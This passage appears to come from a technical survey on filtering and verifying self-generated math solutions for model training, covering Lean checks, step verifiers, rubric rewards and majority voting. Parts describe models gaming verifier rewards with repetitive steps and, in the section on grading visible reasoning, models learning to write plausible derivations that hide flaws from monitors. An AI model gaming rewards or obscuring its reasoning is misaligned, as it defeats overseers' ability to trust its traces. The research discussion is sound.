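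Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, used Lean to filter training data. They sent Lean's error messages back to GPT-4o for up to five attempts, which raised the share of Lean translations that ran from 60% to 87%. On 54 hand-labelled solutions, Lean caught 14 of the flawed ones and missed 3 or 5, while a model judge, o1-mini, caught 10 and missed 7 or 12. The missed counts are uncertain because the rows and columns of the published table appear to be swapped.

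The better filter did not improve fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.38% on GSM8K before training, 81.55% after training on only the verified solutions, and 82.23% after training on everything. These differences are within the noise. Accuracy rose to 83.75% only with added preference training on pairs of verified and rejected solutions. The data set had 3,508 problems, so a small benefit from filtering could have gone undetected.

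Translation has since improved, but it remains the weak point. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, had models translate AIME 2026 problems, together with a proposed answer, into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an acceptable translation on its first call for about 66% of problems, compared with 42% for Goedel-Formaliser-32B, a model built for the task. When the researchers removed the model that compared each translation with the original problem, Lean still certified 11 of the 30 answers, but 5 of them were wrong because the proofs established something other than what the problem asked.

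A Lean proof doesn't show that the English solution is sound, even when the problem has been translated faithfully. Leang and colleagues found that *Magenta*'s written explanations still had gaps after Lean had accepted the proof, and added another judge to compare the two. In self-training, the soundness of the explanation matters more than the proof, because the pipeline already has the correct answer and trains on the explanation. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) had a model write its reasoning in English and then a complete Lean proof. Only 13.77% of attempts on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on a harder set earned the reward for a verified proof. The successful proofs were typically a single automatic command that had little to do with the English reasoning.

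A translator may also silently correct an error, for example by turning 9 × 5 = 50 into 9 × 5 = 45. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) includes a test for this, which changes one number in the English text and checks whether the Lean version changes with it. A team can run the same test on about a hundred steps before relying on a translator. Compiler feedback won't catch a silent correction, because the corrected statement compiles. *MathAdv* (2026) therefore has both a second model and a human expert compare each translated statement with the original. Even experts make mistakes of meaning at a substantial rate, according to work summarized in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

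Translation is unnecessary if the model writes its solutions in Lean from the start. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model this way and bases part of the reward on whether Lean accepts each proof step. This suits a team that wants formal proofs, but it doesn't produce the English solutions that most self-training pipelines need. For English solutions, Lean is most useful on a few hard algebra and number theory problems, where a proof is good evidence that a step is correct and unproved steps should go to a human reader.

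## Checking steps with trained or prompted verifiers

Most steps in an English solution are never correctly translated into a formal language, so a formal proof can't settle them, but a language model can judge them directly. A *step verifier* reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, then outputs a score, usually its estimate of the probability that everything so far is correct. A team can prompt an existing model to do this, but as the detection rates reported earlier show, most models miss many flaws without special training. Training a verifier requires a label for each step, and the source of the labels largely determines which flaws the verifier can catch.

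### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, paid people to label model solutions to GSM8K problems. Annotators saw the problem and a reference solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark were labeled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones "incorrect". The researchers then fine-tuned a language model to predict the label after each step.

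They dropped about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. To make the most of their budget, they labelled only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. A team that wants to filter correct-answer solutions should choose problems differently, because a verifier trained mostly on failed attempts gets few examples of a bad step followed by a correct answer.

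Human step labels are expensive but seem to produce better verifiers. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits Lightman and colleagues with showing in 2023 that verifiers trained on such labels do much better than those trained on final answers, especially at picking the best of several solutions.

### Step labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the annotators with sampling. To label a step, the method cuts the solution off after it and has a model, called the completer, write N continuations, each with a final answer. There are two ways to turn these into a label:

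- The *soft label* is the share of the N continuations that reach the correct answer.
- The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

The hard labels were 86% accurate on GSM8K when a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model generated four continuations from each step. Verifiers trained on soft labels performed about as well as those trained on hard labels.

These labels measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the step is valid. The two usually agree in a solution with a wrong answer, because the success rate drops where the solution goes wrong, but they often disagree when flawed reasoning ends in a correct answer. For example, the solution described earlier gets x = −827 from a wrong equation, then gives the correct x = 73 on the next line. Continuations from the first line would mostly fail, but nearly all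 continuations from the second would succeed, because the answer is already there. The method would therefore label the miracle step as correct.

It would also approve many ordinary errors. When Jia and Mu altered a step in correct GSM8K solutions, only 3.9% of Gemma-2-9B's continuations reached a wrong answer, so a soft label for the altered step would be about 0.96. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that a stronger completer would give better labels. Such a completer should make fewer mistakes after a sound step, but it should also recover more often after a bad one, so its labels may be less useful for finding flaws in solutions that end correctly.

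Answer formats affect the step labels as they affect the outcome filter. If the completer guesses blindly among five options after a wrong step, at least one of four continuations is right with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, and the step then gets the hard label "correct". Very hard problems can cause the opposite error. If only 5% of continuations from a sound step succeed, all four fail 81% of the time, and the step gets the label "incorrect". A verifier trained on such labels would learn to reject sound steps on the problems where a pipeline has the fewest sound solutions.

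The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the method still depends on the final answer and that its labels can be worse than those from people or a language model judge. *Athena* (2025) tries to improve the labels by keeping only the steps that a weak and a strong completer label the same way. This should remove some noise, but if a step already contains the answer, both completers will label it correct even if its reasoning is flawed.

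### Reasoning errors before and after process feedback

In an early study, Uesato and colleagues compared training on final answers with training on solution steps. They started from a language model with 70 billion parameters, drew 96 solutions to each GSM8K test question and selected one. For each version of the model, annotators then checked 200 solutions with correct answers for wrong steps. The table gives the share with wrong steps, which the paper calls trace error. "Answer-checked" means training on the model's own solutions that reached the correct answer, as in STaR.

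| Training | How one solution was selected | Flawed share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-checked solutions | Most common answer | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Answer-checked solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human-written solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Verifier trained on human step labels | 3.5% | 14.1% |
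| Human-written, then answer-checked solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions, then steps chosen by the step-label verifier | Verifier trained on human step labels | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The first two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on its own answer-checked solutions reached many more of its correct answers through flawed reasoning. In one such case, the problem was to find how many face masks a character uses in 2 days at 6 a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

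The paper's abstract reports that reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but those figures don't measure the benefit of step labels. The 14.0% comes from another team's much larger model, which had only been prompted with examples, and the 3.4% comes from a model trained against a verifier that had itself been trained on final answers. In the paper's own comparison, reasoning error was 12.4% with outcome feedback and 3.8% with process feedback. Those two models also started differently, since the outcome-feedback model had seen only five worked examples and the process-feedback model had trained on thousands of human-written solutions.

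The other rows suggest that the starting point matters more than the step labels. A model trained on human-written solutions and then on answer-checked ones had a flawed share of 3.7% without any step labels. For the model trained only on human-written solutions, replacing the outcome-trained verifier with the step-trained one lowered the share from 4.4% to 3.5%. That difference is well within the uncertainty, since the 4.4% could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3% depending on how one counts the cases where annotators disagreed. Human-written solutions are also a form of process feedback, so the results support supervising the reasoning in some way, but they provide little evidence about which way is best.

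Surprisingly, the outcome-trained verifier agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%), which recorded whether the final answer was correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to the task, because a wrong step in a grade-school problem rarely leads to the right answer. In the earlier formula, this means β is small on GSM8K. Where β is large, as with multiple-choice questions, an outcome-trained verifier learns from many bad traces labelled as good, so training does less to teach it the difference.

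### Learning from rejected solutions

An outcome filter normally discards every solution with a wrong answer, which on hard problems is most of them. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used these solutions to train a verifier. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The researchers added the correct ones to the model's training set, as in STaR, and added all of them to a separate set for the verifier. After the last round, they paired correct and wrong solutions to the same problem and trained the verifier to prefer the correct one.

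They used direct preference optimization, the method from the previous section, which minimizes

−log σ(s(correct) − s(wrong)), where s(solution) = λ · log(V(solution | problem) / G(solution | problem)).

V is the probability the verifier assigns to a solution, G is the probability under a fixed reference model, λ is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when V/G is larger for the correct solution than for the wrong one. At test time, the verifier ranks many candidate solutions and the system returns the top one.

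This raised accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 to 12 on programming compared with earlier self-training and verification methods. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model trained this way did better on GSM8K than the original 70-billion-parameter version prompted with eight examples. Repeating the rounds also helped, because a better model makes subtler mistakes for the verifier to learn from.

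V-STaR leaves flawed reasoning in the training set, because the solution-writing model trains on every solution with a correct answer and the verifier only helps to choose among candidates afterward. The verifier's labels also come from final answers or unit tests, so a flawed solution with a correct answer is always the preferred one in its pairs. Suppose 2 of 16 solutions to a hard problem reach the correct answer and one of the two is a lucky guess. In 14 of the 28 possible pairs, the verifier learns to prefer the lucky guess to a failed attempt that may contain better reasoning. A team using the method could take the preferred solutions only from those that have passed a check of their steps.

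### Selecting solutions during reinforcement learning

Ye and colleagues used a step verifier to select solutions for reinforcement learning, while still basing the reward on the final answer. Their method, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), samples more solutions to each problem than it will train on. A verifier with 7 billion parameters scores every step, and a solution's score is the average of its step scores, with a penalty if it has only one step or too many. PROF keeps the highest-scoring solutions among those with correct answers. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or the lowest-scoring ones, so that the two groups stay roughly equal in size.

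In a sample of 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Anthropic's Claude judged 26.28% of those with correct answers to be flawed. Dropping the half of these correct-answer solutions with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, only about 16 percentage points more than dropping a random half would have. The filter lowered the flawed share to about 18% but also removed about 44% of the sound solutions.

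This modest selection still improved the trained models. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended reward" adds the average step score to the reward for a correct answer, and the last two columns show results for PROF's two ways of handling solutions with wrong answers.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
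|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The experiment closest to filtered fine-tuning used a method that trains only on solutions with correct answers. Average accuracy was 37.8% with eight samples per problem and no step filter, and 39.3% when the step verifier chose four of the eight to keep. The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number here, although the gain was small.

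PROF also slightly reduced flawed reasoning in the final models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of correct test solutions after PROF, compared with 8% after plain GRPO. Ye and colleagues compared these figures with 26% for the untrained model. If the two sets of problems are comparable, plain GRPO accounts for most of the drop. They also measured the quality of each step by sampling eight continuations from it, and PROF's model scored between 9.2% and 37.4% higher depending on the benchmark. But this is the *Math-Shepherd* measure, which can't distinguish a sound step from a miracle step.

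### Rewarding solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for a correct answer entirely with a score based on a marking scheme, or *rubric*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each of about 9,000 problems. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and award points for specific actions, such as stating that a denominator can't be zero, proving a pattern for all cases instead of a few, and linking each step to the one before. They dropped problems that Gemini answered incorrectly. Gemini then scored a range of solutions against the rubrics, and they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. This *rubric reward model* scored every solution that Qwen3-4B wrote during 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

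Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has a correct answer and reasoning that passes a judge. On AIME 2024, it rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Ordinary pass@1024 rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the gap between the two measures shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points. Miracle steps fell by 71%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro verified the solutions. It had also written the rubrics and scores used to train the reward model, so the rubric-trained model was both trained and tested on Gemini's judgments of what makes a good solution. The hand labels described earlier provide some independent evidence on whether this skewed the comparison, because people read solutions from both models. Mang and colleagues report that Gemini passed about 83% of the sound solutions from each model, which suggests that it didn't favour the rubric-trained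 one.

In the same hand labels, the flawed share changed much less. People judged about 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 correct-answer solutions (38%) to be flawed, and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%), a difference of little more than one standard error. The rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions and the answer-trained model 251, which is a clearer improvement if both models attempted the same questions equally often. The evidence therefore suggests that the rubric reward made the model better at mathematics, but only weakly suggests that it made a correct answer more likely to come from sound reasoning.

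The 71% fall in miracle steps probably overstates the overall effect, because the counts leave out flawed solutions to which Gemini gave full marks against the rubric. Mang and colleagues excluded these solutions because the reward could not have discouraged them, but they contain the flaws that such a reward misses.

### Verifiers for proofs

Proof-writing tasks have no final answer to check, so the verifier has to supply the whole reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train such a verifier to list a proof's problems and score the proof. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier's reward for its score was 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

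Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full reward even if it invents the errors it lists. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on those grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's verdict on whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

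The proof-writing model then trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment. If a proof deserves 0, the model earns 0.24 out of a possible 1 for saying so with a valid explanation, and nothing if it claims full marks. Before this change, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

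As the proofs improve, the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof several times, used meta-verification to confirm any reported problems, and took the result as the label. These labels replaced human ones in the last two iterations, and the researchers report that they agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. Experts also found that the final system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system used a lot of computation to do this, with up to 64 proofs of a problem at once and 64 checks of each, so the result doesn't measure how reliable a single check is.

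### Training the model to check itself

Several recent methods train one model, or a pair of models, to both solve problems and check solutions. They still mostly judge correctness by the final answer.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own answers were correct, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in each batch. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of problems, almost the same as the 38.9% from ordinary training on solving them, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. But the training labels depend only on whether the answer matches the reference, so a model gets the full reward for approving a lucky guess.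 Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, train solving and self-checking together, with an answer checker providing the reward for both.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used reference solutions to get better labels for the reasoning itself. A model that misses the error in a solution often finds it when it also sees a reference solution. So they trained Qwen3-8B to give, without the reference, the same feedback as a copy of itself that had the reference. The verifier comments on a solution, another model revises it, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds. On problems that the solver got right in fewer than one in five attempts, accuracy reached 27.4% with this verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one.

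They then trained the solver inside this loop, with the verifier frozen and the reward based on the final answer. On the same kind of problem, the solver's first-attempt accuracy without a verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The verifier's quality explains only part of this gain. In a combined test, the solver's first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% after training with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% after training with its own untrained feedback. The study measured only final answers, and part of the verifier's training rewarded it for accepting any solution with a correct answer, so the solver's gains are not evidence that a smaller share of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

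A self-training pipeline can still benefit from showing the reference solution to the verifier but not to the solver. The verifier's labels then draw on some information beyond the final answer, while the solver still writes the training solutions without seeing the answer. As noted earlier, a judge may use the reference to excuse a faulty step, so a team should check a sample of the labels by hand.

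### Choosing a threshold

A verifier that outputs a score needs a cutoff below which the pipeline rejects a solution. Each possible cutoff has a precision (here, the share of rejected solutions that are flawed), a recall (the share of flawed solutions rejected) and a share of sound solutions lost. Papers sometimes treat the sound solutions as the ones to detect, so precision becomes the share of accepted solutions that are sound, and recall the share of sound solutions accepted. On that basis, Mang and colleagues report a precision of 98.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 76% of the solutions it rejected were flawed. Filtering with it would have lowered the flawed share in their sample from 35% to 2%.

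Suppose a team has 10,000 solutions with correct answers. It hand-labels a random 400 and finds that 60 are flawed. It then runs a cheaper verifier on the same 400 and compares four cutoffs. The counts are invented.

| Reject scores below | Flawed rejected (of 60) | Sound rejected (of 340) | Precision | Recall | Sound solutions lost | Flawed share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | — | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |
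| 0.20 | 21 | 7 | 75% | 35% | 2% | 10.5% |
| 0.50 | 36 | 34 | 51% | 60% | 10% | 7.3% |
| 0.80 | 48 | 119 | 29% | 80% | 35% | 5.2% |
| 0.95 | 54 | 221 | 20% | 90% | 65% | 4.8% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.20 to 0.50 rejects 15 more flawed solutions and 27 more sound ones, so 36% of the additional rejections are flawed. That share falls to 12% from 0.50 to 0.80 and to 6% from 0.80 to 0.95. The last increase rejects 102 more sound solutions and 6 more flawed ones.

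How strictly to filter depends on h, the harm from training on a flawed solution divided by the benefit from training on a sound one. Rejecting a group of solutions helps when more than 1/(1 + h) of them are flawed. With h = 1, that limit is 50%, and the team should stop at 0.20. With h = 2, it is 33%, which justifies going to 0.50, and with h = 10, it is 9%, which justifies going to 0.80. A team that only wants correct answers on familiar problems probably has an h below 1, since the training experiments described earlier showed little damage from a small share of flawed solutions. A team whose users read the working has a higher h.

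At a cutoff of 0.50, the filter would reject about 1,750 of the 10,000 solutions, 900 flawed and 850 sound, and leave 8,250. The recall estimate is based on 60 flawed solutions, so its 95% interval runs from 47% to 71%, and about 5% to 9% of the remaining solutions could be flawed. The team should check hard problems separately before choosing the cutoff. A verifier that gives low scores to unfamiliar reasoning may reject most of the sound solutions to those problems, and a single overall figure would not show this.

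The method of combining a solution's step scores into one number also matters. If nine of ten steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the average is 0.865, higher than for a sound solution whose steps all score 0.85. Taking the lowest score instead would catch the bad step, but it would also reject solutions in which a reasoning model makes a mistake and then corrects it. A reasonable compromise is to take the lowest score among the steps that the final derivation uses, if the team can identify them.

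### Filtering once and rewarding continuously

When a team uses a verifier to filter a fixed set of solutions, some flawed ones get through, but the model has already written them all and can't adapt to the verifier. When the verifier's score is a reward, each update makes high-scoring solutions more likely, including those that score highly by mistake, so the next batch contains more of them. The verifier then has to judge solutions unlike those it trained on.

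A small bias can therefore become a large one. Suppose 1% of solutions restate each step, and the verifier passes them 1.2 times as often as the others. If the model copies its training set exactly, about 1.2% of its solutions will restate each step after one round, and about 28% will after 20 rounds with the same verifier.

This happened with the blended reward that Ye and colleagues tested. The model learned to write long solutions full of repetitive steps, which raised the average step score, and its outputs lost almost all their variety. Accuracy ended below that of plain GRPO for all three starting models. PROF avoided this with the same verifier, which it also applied in every batch, but only to choose which solutions to train on. The reward still depended on the final answer, so a high step score could not earn a reward for a wrong answer. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter verifier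 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one hardly changed PROF's average accuracy.

Other experiments rewarded a verifier's score directly without such a collapse. Uesato and colleagues got a lower share of correct answers with flawed reasoning when they trained against a verifier's scores. But they ran only five cycles of choosing the best of 96 candidates and imitating it, which is closer to repeated filtering than to thousands of small updates. Mang and colleagues' rubric reward also improved results over 200 steps, although the solutions became longer too. They argue that length didn't increase the reward, because longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass Gemini's check. That shows Gemini didn't prefer long solutions, but the small reward model that set the reward may have.

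Verifier scores can become inflated even without training. Wu and Raghunathan found that when an untrained verifier and a solver took turns, the scores rose with each revision while accuracy stayed flat. Shao and colleagues address this problem by retraining the verifier on the newest proofs, whereas Mang and colleagues kept theirs fixed and list this as a limitation. Teams that use the score as a reward should at least retrain the verifier as the model changes and reward only solutions with correct final answers.

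### The case against grading visible reasoning

Training a model against a step verifier can raise the verifier's score by improving the reasoning or by changing only how the reasoning looks. A model that guesses an answer might learn to write a plausible derivation around the guess. The reasoning would still be flawed, but the verifier and a person reading the trace would probably both miss the flaw. For a team that monitors its model by reading traces, this would be worse than a step that obviously doesn't follow from the ones before it.

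Baker and colleagues raised this concern in their 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. As of September 2026, OpenAI says it keeps graders from seeing the trace, or chain of thought, during reinforcement learning. The trace may then contain errors and guesses, but the model has had no direct incentive to hide them.

Researchers who reward the process reply that leaving reasoning steps unsupervised doesn't make them sound or readable. Ye and colleagues argue that outcome rewards reinforce flawed reasoning whenever it reaches the right answer, so improving the reasoning requires some supervision of the steps. Uesato and colleagues add that process feedback selects for steps that people can follow, while training on outcomes alone may lead to strategies that nobody understands. They also argue that process feedback removes an incentive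 to tamper, because a model rewarded for each step as judged at the time gains nothing from a step that manipulates later feedback. This argument is strongest when careful people judge the steps, since a model can still gain from steps that exploit a learned verifier's errors.

The two positions conflict less if the verifier grades only the solution that many reasoning models write for the user after their private reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* grades the proof that the model submits, where a reader can see errors. A self-training pipeline can likewise apply its step verifier only to the final written solution, but it then trains on private reasoning that nothing has checked, and the final solution may be a clean proof of something the model had guessed.

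Like a reward, a filter puts pressure on traces, because the model learns to write whatever passes. The pressure from a single pass is much weaker, but it accumulates if the team reuses the verifier in every round. Teams should therefore keep a second check that never influences training, preferably hand labels. If the verifier's estimate of the flawed share falls from 15% to 5% over several rounds, about 140 hand-labelled solutions from the first round and 140 from the last are usually enough to confirm a fall of that size. If the hand labels still show 15%, the model has learned to pass the verifier without reasoning any better.

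## Filtering by agreement among samples or verifiers

A *consensus filter* keeps a solution because several samples or several verifiers agree. When a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer replaces the missing reference answer, which may let a team without reference answers filter by outcome. When several verifiers approve a solution, their agreement is evidence about its reasoning and may help catch flawed solutions that a single well-trained verifier misses. This evidence is weaker the more often the verifiers make the same mistakes.

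### Voting on the answer

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, draws many solutions to a problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. This answer, the *pseudo-label*, replaces the reference answer in an ordinary outcome filter. The method assumes that sound reasoning reaches the same answer more reliably than unsound reasoning does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this assumption can hold in arithmetic and symbolic problems, where several derivations converge, but fails when many samples share a misconception.

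Voting compares final answers without checking the reasoning. If the most common answer is right, the filter keeps the same solutions as a filter that uses the reference answer, including those with flawed reasoning. If it is wrong, every solution the filter keeps has a wrong answer. Suppose 15% of a model's correct-answer solutions have flawed reasoning, and 10% of the solutions that pass the vote come from problems where the most common answer was wrong. Then 10% + 90% × 15% = 23.5% of the kept solutions have a wrong answer or flawed reasoning. In the five-round GSM8K study, which Zhang (2026) also describes in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, voting did about as well as the outcome filter.

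Solutions that agree may share a flaw. Mang and colleagues assembled a challenge set on which all of their model's correct answers came from flawed solutions, so agreement among those solutions was not evidence of sound reasoning.

A team that has reference answers can also use the vote, keeping a solution only if its answer is both correct and common. This removes lucky answers that turn up once in dozens of attempts. In the illustrative pool of 10,000 solutions, keeping only the problems that the model solves in more than half of its attempts would lower the flawed share from 11.5% to 5%. It would also remove 4,000 solutions, including 600 sound ones to the hardest problems. Checking the reasoning on those problems instead is slower, but it keeps the solutions that a model has most to learn from.

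### The consensus trap

The weakness of voting grows when a model trains on its own votes. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model samples 64 solutions to a problem and earns a reward for each one that matches the most common answer. Researchers call TTRL label-free because it needs no reference answers.

TTRL can work at first even when the vote picks the wrong answer. Suppose 4 of the 64 solutions have the correct answer, 8 share one wrong answer, and the other 52 are scattered over many wrong answers. TTRL rewards the 8 and gives nothing to the 4, so 12 rewards are mistaken. The other 52 solutions correctly earn nothing, so 81% of the rewards are right. If training then moves 56 of the 64 solutions to the popular wrong answer and leaves 2 correct, the pseudo-label stays the same, but only 6 of the 64 rewards, or 9%, are right.

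Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL, its solutions became less diverse and it grew more confident in systematic errors. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while pseudo-label accuracy stayed at around 70%. Dropping problems where the winning answer had less than 10% or 20% of the votes improved the pseudo-labels early in training. This advantage disappeared as the model's answers became more uniform, because wrong answers then won by large margins too.

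### Training a verifier on the votes

Pan and colleagues' remedy is to have one model alternate between two roles, generator and verifier. Each cycle goes as follows.

1. As generator, the model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes a draft pseudo-label.
2. As verifier, it judges a sample of the solutions with that answer. The problem stays in training only if more than half of the verdicts are favourable.
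3. The verifier earns a reward for approving solutions with the common answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer. The two kinds of example appear in equal numbers.
4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model writes revised versions, which earn a reward if they reach the pseudo-label.
5. A GRPO update trains the model on all of these outputs, and the next cycle begins.

The votes are noisy but right often enough for the verifier to learn from them, and it can then reject an answer no matter how many solutions share it. During training, pseudo-label accuracy rose from 75% to nearly 88%, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct.

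The three models that Pan and colleagues trained with their method scored 4.7 to 5.9 points higher, averaged over four benchmarks, than when trained with TTRL. Those scores include a second attempt whenever the model judged its first answer wrong, and on first attempts alone the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points. The verifier had to keep learning for the method to work. With the verifier's training switched off, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 33.4% on first attempts, compared with 36.9% for the full method and 33.1% for TTRL.

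The balance in the third step also mattered, because a similar system without that balance learned to reject almost every solution, and its accuracy fell from around 45% to nearly zero. When Pan and colleagues had the verifier judge solutions without reasoning first, its output shrank to phrases such as "The answer is correct", and its verdicts were much less accurate.

CoVerRL does little about flawed solutions with correct answers. It trains the verifier to approve every solution with the common answer, whatever its reasoning, and uses the verdicts only to decide whether to keep the whole problem. If 5 of 16 judged solutions are flawed and the verifier rejects all five, the 11 approvals keep the problem in training, along with the five flawed solutions. A team could adapt the method to drop each solution that the verifier rejects. The verifier would still miss many flaws, since by the end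 of training it still approved about half of the solutions with wrong answers, which should be easier to spot than flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. Pan and colleagues measured only final answers, so the effect on reasoning is unknown.

### Rewards from the model's own confidence

Voting is one of several ways to reward a model for being confident. Others reward solutions that the model considers highly probable, or solutions it writes with little uncertainty about each next token. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards and found that they all sharpen the preferences the model already has.

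For voting, they derive the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the odds of an answer are its share of the samples divided by the share of all other answers, then

new odds of the most common answer = old odds × e^(1/κ),

where κ is the strength of the penalty. With κ = 1, an answer that starts with 30% of the samples would have 54% after one full update, 76% after two and 90% after three. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction, and the formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

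He and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, every solution ends in the answer that was most common at the start, and the solutions with that answer keep their initial relative probabilities. So if 30% of the solutions that reached that answer were flawed at the start, 30% of everything the model writes for that problem will be flawed at the end. The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes, and a real model uses the same weights for every problem, so actual shares may drift, but the reward does not favour sound traces over flawed ones.

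In one set of experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Voting rewards at first matched or beat rewards based on reference answers, but accuracy later fell while the voting reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the decline, but performance eventually got worse under nearly all settings, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Rewarding high probability made solutions ever shorter, and rewarding low uncertainty often filled them with repeated text. Training on 25 problems one at a time changed the model's most probable answer between right and wrong in only three cases.

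Confidence-based rewards fail when the model's confidence doesn't track correctness, and a large training set makes this more likely. Over 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. In one run, the most common answers to 32 training problems were nearly all wrong, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024. A better benchmark score after label-free training is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on correct answers, let alone sound reasoning.

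To predict whether a model suits reinforcement learning, He and colleagues propose training it on votes and recording the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Seven models reached that point after 34 to 383 steps, and those that took longer generally gained more from ordinary training with reference answers. He and colleagues say the test needs no reference answers, but counting correct rewards, as they define them, does. A team that wants to filter by votes should have a few hundred problems with known answers anyway, to check how often the most common answer is right at each level of agreement, with a separate check for hard problems.

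### Requiring several verifiers to agree

Agreement among verifiers could reveal flawed reasoning, because each verifier reads the trace. A panel helps more when its members miss different flaws. Suppose three verifiers each pass 40% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones, and a solution must pass all three. If their errors are independent, 6.4% of flawed solutions (0.4³) and about 73% of sound ones (0.9³) survive.

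Now suppose 30% of flawed solutions pass every verifier, perhaps because they contain a plausible claim that most models accept. Each verifier still accepts 40% of flawed solutions overall, so it accepts one in seven of the remaining 70%. If the verifiers' errors on that 70% are independent, 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ = 30.2% of flawed solutions pass all three. In both cases, if false rejections are independent, 0.9³ = 73% of sound solutions pass.

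The table applies these rates to 10,000 correct-answer solutions, 15% of which are flawed. It also includes a rule that keeps a solution if at least two of three verdicts are favourable.

| Rule | Sound solutions kept | Flawed solutions kept, independent misses | Flawed solutions kept, shared misses | Flawed share left, independent | Flawed share left, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 40% | 40% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
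| Two of three must pass | 97% | 35% | 34% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| All three must pass | 73% | 6.4% | 30% | 1.5% | 6.8% |

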